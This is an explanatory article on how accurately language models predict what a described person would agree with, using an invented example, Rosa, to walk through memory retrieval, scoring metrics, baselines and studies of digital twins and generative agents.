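# How reliably can a language model say what a described person would agree with?

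## What is the model being asked, and what counts as a right answer?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write text from huge amounts of existing text. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have asked these models to answer questions as a particular person would. They describe the person in the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers), add a record of what the person has said and done, and ask whether that person would agree with some statement. The person may be a real survey respondent or a fictional character. The model's reply is an attribution, meaning it ascribes a view to the person, rightly or wrongly.

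The model attributes views to a person based on a profile, which is a short, fixed description of their age, work, background and traits. It usually also draws on a memory store, which is saved text about the person, such as interview transcripts, past answers, events and earlier remarks. Its answer may be a yes or no, a vote, or a number on a scale.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) defines the task formally. Each participant *i* has a function *u<sub>i</sub>* that scores every possible statement by how accurately and completely it captures their viewpoint. A "discriminative query" takes *i* and a statement *α* and returns *u<sub>i</sub>(α)*. The paper's proofs assume that the query always returns the true score, but in practice a language model estimates it from what the participant wrote. The statement may be one that nobody had thought of when the participant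 wrote, so there is often no rating to look up, and the model has to extrapolate.

People ask models this kind of question in quite different settings, including simulated societies and survey research. *Generative Agents* (2023) filled a small virtual town with invented characters who keep a running stream of memories, and *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists successors, including a society of more than 10,000 agents for studying universal basic income. Survey researchers usually call a model a digital twin when it is prompted with one real person's data to answer as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to about 500 questions.

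Models also stand in for participants in deliberation. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an agent interviews its user, keeps a free-text memory of the user's views, and then writes opinions and ranks proposed statements in the user's name. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) extends the idea to politicians, with agents that draw on the parliamentary records of Swiss lawmakers. Other work concerns personal assistants with memory. *AlpsBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can turn old conversations into stored preferences, each marked as explicit or implicit. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) separates benchmarks of plain recall from benchmarks of whether an assistant applies a remembered preference when it is relevant.

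A mistake matters much more in some of these uses than in others. In a virtual town, a wrong attribution makes one character a little incoherent. On Habermolt, it misrepresents the views of a real person, who may not notice because users need not be aware of most of the deliberations their agent joins.

### Rosa

An invented example makes the task concrete. Rosa is 61, a retired bus driver, and votes for a left-wing party. That is her profile. Her memory store has three entries:

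- M1: she told a neighbour that turbines spoil the bay.
- M2: she signed a petition to keep the bus line public.
- M3: she complained last week about her heating bill.

A model has to say whether Rosa would agree with each of three statements.

| Statement | Evidence in the memory store | Best-supported answer |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Buses should stay public | M2 supports it | Agree |
| S2: More turbines should be built on our coast | M1 contradicts it, though her party suggests yes | Disagree |
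| S3: The voting age should be 16 | None | No basis for a judgement |

Even S1 takes a small inference, because Rosa signed a petition about one bus line and the statement is about buses in general. Her old job makes that inference smaller. S2 is harder, because M1 is a remark about how the bay looks, and a person can find turbines ugly and still want more of them. But M1 is the only thing Rosa has said about turbines, and it is better evidence of her view than her party's programme is. M3 is a distraction, because someone worried about heating costs might favour turbines for cheap power or oppose them for fear of higher charges.

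For S3, the model has only the profile. Her party may want votes at 16, but that doesn't establish her own view. The supported response is to abstain, meaning to say that the record gives no basis for a judgement.

Many systems have no way to express that. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Fish and colleagues, includes a prompt that asks how far a user would agree with a statement on a scale from 1 to 6. But the instructions define the scale by how much of the user's opinion the statement captures, and the lowest score covers a statement that is "either heavily incomplete, or contradicts / is orthogonal" to what the user wrote. S2, which Rosa has spoken against, and S3, which she has never mentioned, could therefore both score 1. This does little harm if the aim is to find statements that represent people well, since neither represents Rosa, but it makes the scale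 a poor way to find out what she opposes.

### Neither the model's opinion nor the town's

Asking a model whether Rosa wants more turbines is different from asking it whether there should be more turbines. With no person in the prompt, the reply reflects the model's training, and researchers study those default leanings separately. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes agents instructed to imitate one particular participant, whereas an earlier HAI brief by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues deals with whose opinions language models reflect. In practice, the two questions can get mixed up. If a model returns its default answer whoever is in the prompt, some of its attributions will still be correct, but they won't depend on how the prompt describes Rosa.

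Estimating what share of a population agrees is a different task, and success at it is easy to mistake for success with individuals. Suppose 100 people live near the bay and 60 of them want more turbines. A model that predicts that 60 residents agree and 40 disagree has the share exactly right, even if it is wrong about many of them, because the errors cancel in the total. If it picked the 60 at random, it would be right about 52 residents on average, and in the worst case about only 20.

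*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) emulates an electorate by having a model predict one vote per voter profile, using the majority answer if the model answers several times. The paper measures individual and group accuracy separately, first counting how many individual votes match, then adding up the votes and comparing group results. The two can differ widely. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports, from two evaluations covering several models, that digital twins can reproduce average human effects while giving little information about which people differ from the average.

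A thought experiment in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows why the average and spread of predictions can't establish whether a model predicts each person's answers correctly. Shuffling all the predictions for one question among the respondents leaves the average and spread unchanged, but it breaks the link between each prediction and its person, which attribution depends on. Of the 52 empirical papers in the review that apply simulated respondents, only 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

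### What can serve as the truth

For a real person, the obvious standard is the person's own answer. The tester asks the person the question, keeps the answer from the model, and compares it with the model's answer. A stated view is any opinion the person has expressed, and a held-out view is one the tester keeps out of the prompt to use as a test. If M1 stays in Rosa's memory store while the tester scores S2, the test measures whether the model can find and apply a remark she made. If the tester removes M1, the test measures whether the model can predict a view from everything else about her. Both are worth knowing, but the scores aren't comparable.

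Toubia and colleagues split each participant's data in this way. One file holds the answers that go into the prompt, another holds the answers the model must predict, and a third holds the participant's answers to those same questions in a later survey wave. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) splits by date. It uses a long-running panel of Dutch households, builds each persona from answers before 2023, and scores it on what the same respondent said from 2023 on. A split by date is more demanding because respondents' changes of mind count against the model. It is also closer to how a stand-in works, since a stand-in has to answer new questions using old information.

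A guess about an invented character's view can be right or wrong only if that view has been stated, either by the character's author or by the character earlier in the story or simulation. S3 therefore works out differently depending on whether Rosa is real. A real Rosa would have some reaction to votes at 16 if a researcher asked her, so a guess of "agree" could be right by luck. If Rosa is invented, a confident "agree" adds a new fact about her unless someone has already written what she thinks.

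Work on invented characters has often used a looser standard. *Generative Agents* had 100 participants compare a character's interview answers from four versions of the system and from a human writer, and judge how believable they were. Believability is a suitable standard for a virtual town, but it can't show that an attribution is correct, because the errors that matter most here are believable. It is plausible that Rosa, a left-wing voter of 61, wants more turbines on the coast, but she told her neighbour the opposite. A judge who saw only her profile would probably accept the wrong answer and might mark down the right one as out of character.

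Another possible standard applies when the model stands in for a person in a collective decision. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) counts a stand-in as a good representative if it leads the decision procedure to the same outcome as the person's own participation would have. This is a reasonable aim for a voting system, but it allows more errors about individual views. If the town approves the turbines by a large majority, a stand-in that misreports Rosa's vote still meets this standard, because the outcome is the same.

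### Scoring the answers

The simplest measure is exact match: the share of attributions identical to the true answer. With *N* answers, where *y<sub>j</sub>* is the true one and *ŷ<sub>j</sub>* the model's,

$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_j = y_j],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A model that follows Rosa's party on S1 and S2 answers "agree" to both and scores one half.

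Exact match doesn't account for how close a wrong answer is on a scale. If Rosa would choose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a model that answers 6 gets the same zero as a model that answers 1. Many studies therefore divide the mean absolute deviation (the average distance between true and predicted answers) by the range of the scale, then subtract the result from one. The range here is 6, so the model that answers 6 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. On a yes-or-no question, coded 0 and 1, this score is the same as exact match.

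Partial credit can give the same score whether or not the model correctly identifies that a person agrees. Suppose the model's answer for Rosa is 5, mild agreement. It scores 0.667 if her true answer is 3, mild disagreement, and also if her true answer is 7, which is on the agreement side. An evaluation of agreement should therefore also count how often the model's answer falls on the correct side of the midpoint.

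People don't always give the same answer when asked a question again. Normalised accuracy accounts for this by dividing the model's accuracy by test-retest agreement, which is how often people repeat their own answers, commonly after two weeks. The best-known example is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which used interviews with 1,052 Americans. In the study's first version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the simulations matched 68.85% of participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. Participants matched 81.25% of their own answers, so the normalised accuracy was 0.85.

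Press accounts and later papers often repeat the 85% figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) rightly points out that it is not a raw agreement rate; roughly three in ten answers were wrong.

Normalising also raises the score for random guessing. In the data of Toubia and colleagues, twins running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.72% and the participants' own retest scored 81.72%, for a normalised accuracy of about 0.88. But random guessing scored 59.17%, which normalises to 0.72. The twins covered about 56% of the distance from chance to the retest, which is a fairer description of their performance than 0.88.

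A model can match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own on a retest, at least when scored by exact match. If someone says "agree" on 80% of days and "disagree" on the rest, independently each time, two of their answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always says "agree" for this person is right 80% of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68). Real answers aren't this random, but the example shows that a score near 1 needn't mean the model has captured everything about a person. An invented character can't be retested, so normalised accuracy isn't available in the usual sense.

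### What to compare a score with

An accuracy figure means little until one knows what a model could score with less information, or with none. Four comparisons are useful:

- **Random answers.** With two options, guessing is right half the time. Under the partial-credit measure the level depends on where people's answers lie. On a 1 to 7 scale, random answers earn 0.5 against a true 7 and about 0.71 against a true 4.
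- **The empty-profile baseline.** The model gets the same question with no information about the person. For S2 it would see the sentence about turbines and nothing about Rosa.
- **The demographics-only baseline.** The model gets facts such as age, sex, education and party. For Rosa that is a retired woman of 61 who votes left.
- **The typical answer.** Everyone gets the average or most common human answer to the question. This needs no language model, but it does need other people's answers.

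Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the first three on 164 outcomes with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Under the partial-credit measure, random answers scored 0.629, the empty profile 0.734, demographics alone 0.746, and the full record of each participant's earlier answers 0.748. The empty profile, which gave the model no information about the person, therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of the full record's improvement over random answers. Newer models also score high without such information. In the Dutch panel, Jia and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, given no respondent information, matched 47.8% of answers on one of their two tasks.

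The most common answer is also a hard baseline to beat. In the current version of the study by Park and colleagues, predicting the sample's most common answer for every participant matches 59.3% of the survey answers, while random guessing matches 35%.

Rosa's party and her petition suggest the same answer on S1 but opposite answers on S2. A demographics-only model will probably get S1 right, so a correct answer there is no evidence that the memory store helped. Baselines matter most when a test consists mostly of statements like S1, because a system can then score well while ignoring the memory store.

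### Two kinds of correlation

Some studies report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two lists of answers rise and fall together. There are two ways to compute it, and they measure nearly opposite things.

Suppose Rosa and two neighbours, Karim and Ines, fill in a questionnaire, rating each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A model has learned how popular each statement is in the town, and for each one it gives the same answer for all three people.

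| Statement | Rosa | Karim | Ines | Model, for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses should stay public | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| The library should open on Sundays | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| More turbines should be built on our coast | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| The voting age should be 16 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For each person, we can correlate their answers with the model's down the column, across questions. The correlation is 0.77 for Rosa, 0.72 for Karim and 0.97 for Ines. These correlations are high even though the model can't tell the three neighbours apart, because all three like public buses more than votes at 16, as does nearly everyone else in town. The partial-credit score is also high, at 0.86.

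The correlation can also be computed along the row, for one question across people. On turbines, Rosa, Karim and Ines answered 2, 6 and 4, and the model answered 4, 4 and 4. Because the model's answers don't vary, the correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues record such cases as zero. A statement's popularity can't raise this correlation, since a model scores above zero only if it distinguishes people who like turbines from people who don't.

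The difference is large in real data. For each participant in Peng's study, Ahn and colleagues correlated the GPT-4.1 twin's predictions with the participant's answers across questions. The correlations averaged 0.35. When they replaced the twin's predictions with the mean answers of all the other participants, which contain no information about the individual, the average rose to 0.415. The mean answer was also more accurate than the language model in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

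One fair objection to this comparison is that the mean answer uses other people's replies to the same question, which the language model never saw. Ahn and colleagues say Jia's team left majority-answer baselines out of their comparison for this reason. No such replies exist for a brand-new question, so a model that can guess the typical answer is useful there. But the objection only supports using the model to predict typical answers. Someone who claims that a system captures Rosa in particular should show that it does better than treating her as an average resident. The systems in the four datasets ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1, all well behind the best models of late 2026, so the margins may have changed, but the arithmetic in the table holds for any model.

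Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people separately for each question, and the average was about 0.20. They note that the interview study's much higher correlation was calculated across questions for each participant, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

Correlation across people also doesn't measure whether the answers are at the right level. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographics-only model might predict 3 for both, while a model with the full record might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point per person, so they are equally accurate, but only the model with the full record puts the two people in the right order. That helps a researcher who wants to know who feels less in control, but it may not be enough for a stand-in that has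 to vote. If a model puts Rosa at 5 on turbines and Karim at 7, it may have ranked them correctly but wrongly cast Rosa's vote for the turbines.

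## How does a model get from stored memories to an answer?

A language model does not retain any information about Rosa between prompts, so each time someone asks what she would think, a program has to build a prompt from her profile and memory store, add the question, and convert the model's output into an answer. The system's designers decide what to record about her, which entries to include, how to word the question, what form the answer can take, and how to extract it from the output. Any of these decisions can change what view the system attributes to her, even with the same model and person.

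### Scoring memories

The best-known design comes from *Generative Agents*, whose 25 characters ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Each character starts with a one-paragraph description, which the program splits at the semicolons into separate memories. John Lin, a pharmacist, starts with a memory that he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind, and the program stores this view in the same form as a fact about his job. As the simulation runs, the program adds a sentence for each thing the character does or perceives, and records when it created and last used each entry.

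The store soon outgrew the prompts of 2023, so the program had to practise retrieval, picking a few entries for each question. It scores every entry on three things:

- **Recency** shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry. It falls to 0.89 after a day, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after 30 days.
- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10. The program asks the language model for it when it creates the entry, in a prompt that puts brushing one's teeth at 1 and a break-up at 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date.
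- **Relevance** measures how close the entry is to the current question. The program converts both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and calculates their cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction.

The program rescales each of the three so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Then it adds them:

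$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

The paper sets all three weights (the *α*s) to 1. The highest-scoring entries go into the prompt until the space runs out.

Suppose someone asks about S2 (more turbines on the coast) after Rosa's memory store has grown for some months. The scores below are invented, and entries not shown score lower.

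| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3: complained about her heating bill | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| M2: signed the bus petition | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| M1: said turbines spoil the bay | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.45 |

If the prompt has room for two entries, it includes the heating bill and the petition but not M1, even though M1 has the highest relevance and is the only entry about turbines. From the other two, a model could reasonably conclude that a left-wing voter with high energy costs wants more turbines, and someone checking that reasoning against the prompt would find nothing wrong.

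Changing the relevance weight slightly, to 1.1, would have prevented the error, because M1 would then score 1.535 and M2 1.52, and the program would retrieve M1. Equal weights suit a character who has to decide what to do next, because recent events matter a lot for that decision. They work less well for opinions, since someone who disliked turbines in spring probably still does in autumn. Recency helps if Rosa has changed her mind and the store holds both views. But an entry's recency resets only when the program retrieves it, so a view that nobody asks about gets steadily harder to retrieve.

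*Generative Agents* reports errors in retrieving memories. When asked about a Valentine's Day party, the character Tom wasn't sure there would be one, but he remembered planning to discuss the election there. The program had retrieved his plan for the party but not his memory of hearing about it.

What a program retrieves also depends on how it measures relevance. Jia and colleagues built one version of their personas that retrieves a respondent's earlier answers by shared words and another that retrieves them by meaning. If Rosa had said "leave that view alone", a search for shared words would miss the remark because it has no content words in common with S2. A search by meaning is more likely to find it.

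### Reflections

To answer some questions, the model needs a generalisation that no single entry contains. In *Generative Agents*, a user asks Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. Using observations alone, the model picks Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus sees most often but only in passing. The system therefore adds reflections, general statements about a character that the model writes from the stored entries. With reflections, the model picks Maria, who shares Klaus's interest in research.

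The program writes reflections whenever the importance scores of the latest events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It shows the model the 100 most recent entries and asks for the three most salient questions that those entries could answer. It then retrieves entries for each question and asks the model for five insights, each citing the numbered entries that support it. The program saves the insights in the memory store with pointers to those entries, and later reflections can build on them.

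The model might infer from M1 and M2 that Rosa wants to protect what belongs to the town. This reflection would help with S1, on public buses, but it is less useful than M1 for S2, because a wind farm owned by the town might also seem worth protecting. It would still compete with M1 for space in the prompt, and the scoring formula doesn't penalize it for being an inference. A mistaken reflection can also cause mistakes in later ones, though a tester can use the pointers to trace it back to what Rosa said.

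### Using the whole record or a summary

Newer models can take much longer prompts, so retrieval is often unnecessary. Park and colleagues give Claude Opus 5.5 a participant's entire interview, 6,491 words on average, along with up to four survey questions and an instruction to imitate that person. Without a retrieval step, the program can't leave out a remark that would have decided the answer.

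Park and colleagues identify two ways a model gets from an interview to an answer. Sometimes the participant has already given the answer while talking about something else, and the model only needs to find it. In other cases the model infers the answer, for example that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

A long record can make both harder. *Generative Agents* warns that a full memory store can distract the model, and *Generative Social Choice* (2023) notes that models may not use everything in a long prompt effectively. These warnings concern models much less capable than those of late 2026. Length is still a drawback, because the program must resend the whole record with every new batch of questions, and a character's store may grow until it no longer fits in the prompt.

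A summary takes less compute, but its writer has to guess what later questions will be about. When *Generative Agents* summarised everything the café owner Isabella had experienced and asked what she was passionate about, the reply was bland, covering collaborations and cleanliness. Retrieved memories produced a more specific answer, which included the party she was planning. A summary could easily leave out Rosa's view of the turbines, even if it accurately described her as someone who values public services, worries about bills and loves the landscape.

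Careful instructions can reduce what a summary loses. The summary prompt in *Generative Social Choice* asks for the aspects that matter most to the person, specific details, relevant background and an overall summary. The aspects and details must be enough to "mostly reconstruct" the person's opinion. The researchers also expected summaries to limit bias from people's writing styles. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) asks for a profile that addresses the person as "you" and emphasizes how strongly they hold their views and what rules they decide by. It forbids unsupported specifics, such as a job or a number of children, and asks the model to explain how the survey answers support each trait it infers.

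Park and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy when they replaced interviews with bullet-point summaries. Designers can also combine the methods. For two of their personas, Jia and colleagues put both a profile and the earlier answers closest to the question in the prompt, so those answers could supply details missing from the profile.

Some simulations leave older memories out of the prompt. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulate people discussing a controversial statement over seven rounds and keep only the last four interactions in the prompt. An older exchange still matters only if it has influenced what the person now argues. They chose this limit partly because accumulated opinions can reinforce themselves. This is sensible in a study of how opinions shift, but it is a poor basis for attribution, because Rosa's remark about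 the bay would drop out of the prompt after four more conversations.

### Storing the stance itself

The systems described so far store text, and the model works out the person's position from it each time. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the position on one chosen proposition as a number *S*, from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour).

When a message arrives, a language model extracts the arguments in it and marks each as for or against the proposition. Each argument also gets a strength between 0 and 1, either from the language model or from a separate program trained on people's ratings of arguments. If a new argument closely resembles an existing one on the same side, the system keeps the stronger of the two active and archives the other, so that repeating a point doesn't count twice. It then calculates the stance from the active arguments:

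$$L = \sum_i p_i \ln(1 + s_i\gamma_i), \qquad S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-L}} - 1$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the argument's strength. The multiplier *γ<sub>i</sub>* is a setting called anchoring for arguments the character starts with, and one called uptake for later ones. High anchoring makes the original view persist, and high uptake makes the character easier to persuade.

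Suppose Rosa starts with one argument against more turbines, that they spoil the bay, and its strength is 0.8. If anchoring is also 0.8, her stance is −0.24. A neighbour then argues that turbines would lower bills, an argument with a strength of 0.6. With uptake at 0.4, her stance moves to −0.14, and with uptake at 1 it moves to −0.01. Every active argument counts, so age alone can't remove her objection about the bay.

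The design also separates remembering an argument from accepting it. An ordinary memory store might hold "Rosa's neighbour said turbines would lower bills", and a model that retrieves it could treat it as evidence of what Rosa thinks. In *Belief Engine*, uptake determines how much the neighbour's argument changes her view.

The uptake setting has a large effect. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a character running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, argued for compulsory voting over 15 rounds of counter-arguments. Its stance started at about 0.93 and ended at 0.81 with uptake set to 0.2, but at −0.49 with uptake set to 1.

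Real people were harder to reproduce. Yang and colleagues applied the formula to 2,495 records of people who had stated an opinion before and after an online discussion, using the arguments each person received. On a scale from −1 to 1, the root mean square error in the final stance was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for assuming that nobody changed their mind. For the 542 people who moved in the direction of the arguments, the formula did much better than that assumption, with an error of 0.395 compared with 0.718. But researchers can identify that group only after seeing the final opinions, so the result doesn't help predict what a new person will think.

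A stance store can lose the reasons behind a view. Rosa and Karim might both have a stance of −0.2, Rosa because she cares about the bay and Karim because he distrusts the energy company. They would respond differently to a proposal for turbines far out at sea. The store also covers only the propositions somebody set up in advance. A stance of 0 can mean either that the arguments balance or that there are none. For S3, votes at 16, the program would have to check the list of arguments to tell which.

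### Wording the question

Once the prompt contains the evidence, the designer can ask the model to answer as Rosa, to predict her answer, or to rate how well the statement captures her view. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes prompts that assign the role directly ("You are…") from prompts that describe someone in the third person ("Think of…") and prompts written as an interview for the model to continue. It hypothesizes that answering as a person and answering about a person can produce different portrayals. A model playing a retired bus driver may give an answer that sounds like one, whereas a model predicting her answer may rely more on how people like her usually vote.

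Prompts often mix asking the model to predict a person's answer with asking it to answer as that person. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the instructions ask the model to predict how a person would answer. The question that follows addresses the model as a survey respondent and asks for "your answer", and the last line asks for a prediction again. The distinction may matter less with strong models and detailed records. Park and colleagues tried several prompt variants and levels of reasoning effort with Claude Opus 5.5 on 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy.

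Instructions about uncertainty probably matter more, at least for statements like S3. Under one prompt in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the model should prefer moderate responses if it is uncertain. Under another, it should start from what people in the country tend to think and adjust for the individual. Jia and colleagues ask for the response "most consistent with the available evidence" and require exactly one answer per question. On votes at 16, the model would probably place Rosa near the middle of the scale under the first prompt, near her country's average under the second, and near her party's position under the third. None of these answers would draw on anything Rosa has said, but the instructions don't allow the model to reply that it has no basis for a judgement.

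Asking how well a statement captures Rosa's view is different from asking whether she agrees with it. She agrees that buses should stay public, but if she also cares about fares, night services and drivers' pay, that statement captures only a small part of her opinion on transport. It could therefore get a low rating even though she agrees with it completely.

### Choosing a format and reading off the answer

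A yes-or-no format is easy to score but hides doubt, because a model can answer "yes" whether it finds agreement 51% or 99% likely. A graded scale adds information, but a rating of 5 out of 7 for Rosa could mean either that the model has evidence she agrees mildly or that it is unsure whether she agrees strongly or not at all. Asking for the probability of each option distinguishes these cases. Park and colleagues asked the model for such probabilities for 200 of their participants and graded them with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between each probability and the person's actual answer.

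There are also several ways to extract an answer. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for putting questionnaires to language models, groups them into three families:

- **Token probabilities.** A model generates text in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. The program reads the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the answer options.
- **Restricted generation.** The program allows only the listed options as output, sometimes after a passage of reasoning. It can also require the model to write out a probability for each option.
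- **Open generation.** The model answers freely, and a second step classifies the text.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods from these families in *Survey Response Generation*. They generated 32 million answers to four political surveys, using ten Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They scored individual predictions with a version of the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

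In the three surveys about vote choice, making the model pick one listed option scored between 0.15 and 0.24 higher than reading the probabilities of the first token. The fourth survey is closer to asking what a person would agree with, since it had seven questions about social change on a five-point scale. There the same advantage was 0.015, which was not statistically significant, and having the model reason before choosing worked best, with a gain of 0.052. Ahnert and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't consistently help. That is right for the four surveys together, but their results leave open whether it helps with graded opinions.

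They also checked whether the answers stayed the same after trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the options or replacing their names with letters. They measured consistency with a statistic that equals 1 when the answers are identical and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Among the largest models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, having the model pick a listed option scored 0.74, while using its first-token probabilities scored 0.27. A low score means that the view attributed to Rosa can depend on whether "agree" comes first or last in the list. All ten models are much weaker than the best models of December 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed, but a tester can check for it by asking each question twice, the second time with the options reversed.

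### A rating query in full

*Generative Social Choice* tests a complete pipeline against ratings from real people. In the paper's current version, the discriminative query uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to predict how well a new statement captures a participant's view of abortion policy.

In the survey, 100 US residents each answered four background questions in their own words, including whether abortion should be legal and where their beliefs came from, and then summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated how well each of five example statements captured their viewpoint, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained every rating.

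The prompt describes the model as a text-completion tool that helps a user fill out a survey. It lists the participant's questions and answers word for word, followed by the participant's earlier ratings and explanations, and then adds a rating question about the new statement. The model must give its best guess at the user's answer. The earlier ratings serve as worked examples that show whether this participant readily gives high ratings.

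Because the answer is a single digit, the program can read the model's probability for each rating and return the probability-weighted average. This average can be a fraction, such as 3.4, so ties between participants are rarer. It also hides some of the model's uncertainty. If the model gives a probability of one half to 0 and one half to 6, the program returns 3, or "well", even though the model gave that rating zero probability.

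Each test prompt left out one of a participant's five ratings and included the other four, and the model predicted the missing one. Doing this for every participant and statement gave 500 predictions, with an average error of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale.

They were more interested in the order of the predictions, because their method for choosing representative statements uses the query to rank participants. For every pair of predictions whose true ratings differed, they checked whether the query put the higher-rated one first, counting ties as half right. The query scored 86.7%, compared with 50% for a query that always gives the same answer. It rarely got the order wrong when the true ratings were more than one point apart.

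A query could do well on this measure just by knowing which statements are popular, or which participants give high ratings. The authors therefore split the pairs:

| Pairs compared | What the query has to tell apart | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with different ratings | Participants, statements or both | 86.7% |
| Same participant, two statements | Which statement suits this person better | 87.4% |
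| Same statement, two participants | Which person it suits better | 83.3% |

The 83.3% is the most informative figure for attribution because a statement's popularity can't contribute to it, for the same reason that popularity can't raise a correlation across people. It shows that the query distinguishes between individuals.

The test was fairly easy, though. The participants had already said what they thought about abortion, so the model was applying those views to a new wording. Two of the five example statements were also near duplicates, both in favour of legal abortion, and their ratings correlated at 0.88. When the model had to predict the rating of one, the prompt still contained the participant's rating of the other. A program that copied the rating of the most similar statement might also have done well, and would have been a harder baseline to beat than a constant answer.

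### What the 2025 version changed

The 2025 follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, adapts the query to people who have never filled in a survey. The query works from any text about a person, such as a review of a medicine or comments on a town's future, but it has no earlier ratings to show how the person uses a scale.

While building it, the authors noticed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements too favourably. Almost anyone can accept "our coast matters", but it says little about what Rosa wants. The new query therefore asks GPT-4o for two scores from 1 to 6. Agreement measures how far the person would agree with the details of the statement, and specificity measures how many details of the person's opinion the statement contains. The program combines them:

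$$\text{utility} = \text{agreement} - c\cdot\frac{6-\text{specificity}}{5}$$

In the paper, *c* is 1, so a completely generic statement loses one point. If "our coast matters" gets 6 for agreement and 1 for specificity, its utility is 5. A detailed statement about turbines and the bay that gets 5 for agreement and 6 for specificity also has a utility of 5. For someone who only wants to know whether Rosa agrees, the agreement score alone is the better choice. Even that score doesn't separate opposition from irrelevance, because its lowest level again covers both.

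The test of the query used votes from Polis, an online platform where people submit comments and vote on those of others. It sampled five upvotes and five downvotes from each of 51 users who had cast enough votes in both directions. For 84% of the users, the query's average score was higher for the comments they had upvoted than for those they had downvoted. A separate query that reasons step by step, used to evaluate the paper's results, also reached 84%.

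The 84% figure overstates how well the query predicts single votes, because averaging five scores on each side removes much of the error in the individual scores. If the scores scatter independently around their averages in a bell curve, and equally for every user, 84% on averages of five corresponds to about 67% for one upvoted comment against one downvoted comment. Which users were easy to predict also depended on the query. Across users, the gap between the average scores for upvoted and downvoted comments had a correlation of only 0.13 between the two queries. For eight users, only one query got the direction of the gap right, and each query did so for four of them.

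## How much does a richer record of the person improve the answers?

The record usually relates to the question only indirectly, unlike in the abortion test. The study by Park and colleagues is the fullest test of how much such a record helps, because it simulates the same 1,052 US adults from five different kinds of information. The 2024 version used GPT-4o, and the current version, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5.

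### Two hours of interview

In the summer of 2024, each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer followed a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a study of American life by other researchers. Park and colleagues chose an outside script so that they couldn't tailor it to the questions they would later predict. The script starts with the participant's life story and moves on to family, work, health, money, religion, politics and policing. GPT-4o added an average of 82 follow-up questions per person to the 99 in the script.

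The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS) and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Each participant has five simulations, which differ only in what the prompt contains:

- **Demographics:** a few sentences giving ideology, party, race, gender and age.
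- **Self-description:** a short paragraph the participant wrote about themselves.
- **Survey:** the participant's answers to the other survey questions.
- **Interview:** the full transcript.
- **Combined:** the transcript and the survey answers.

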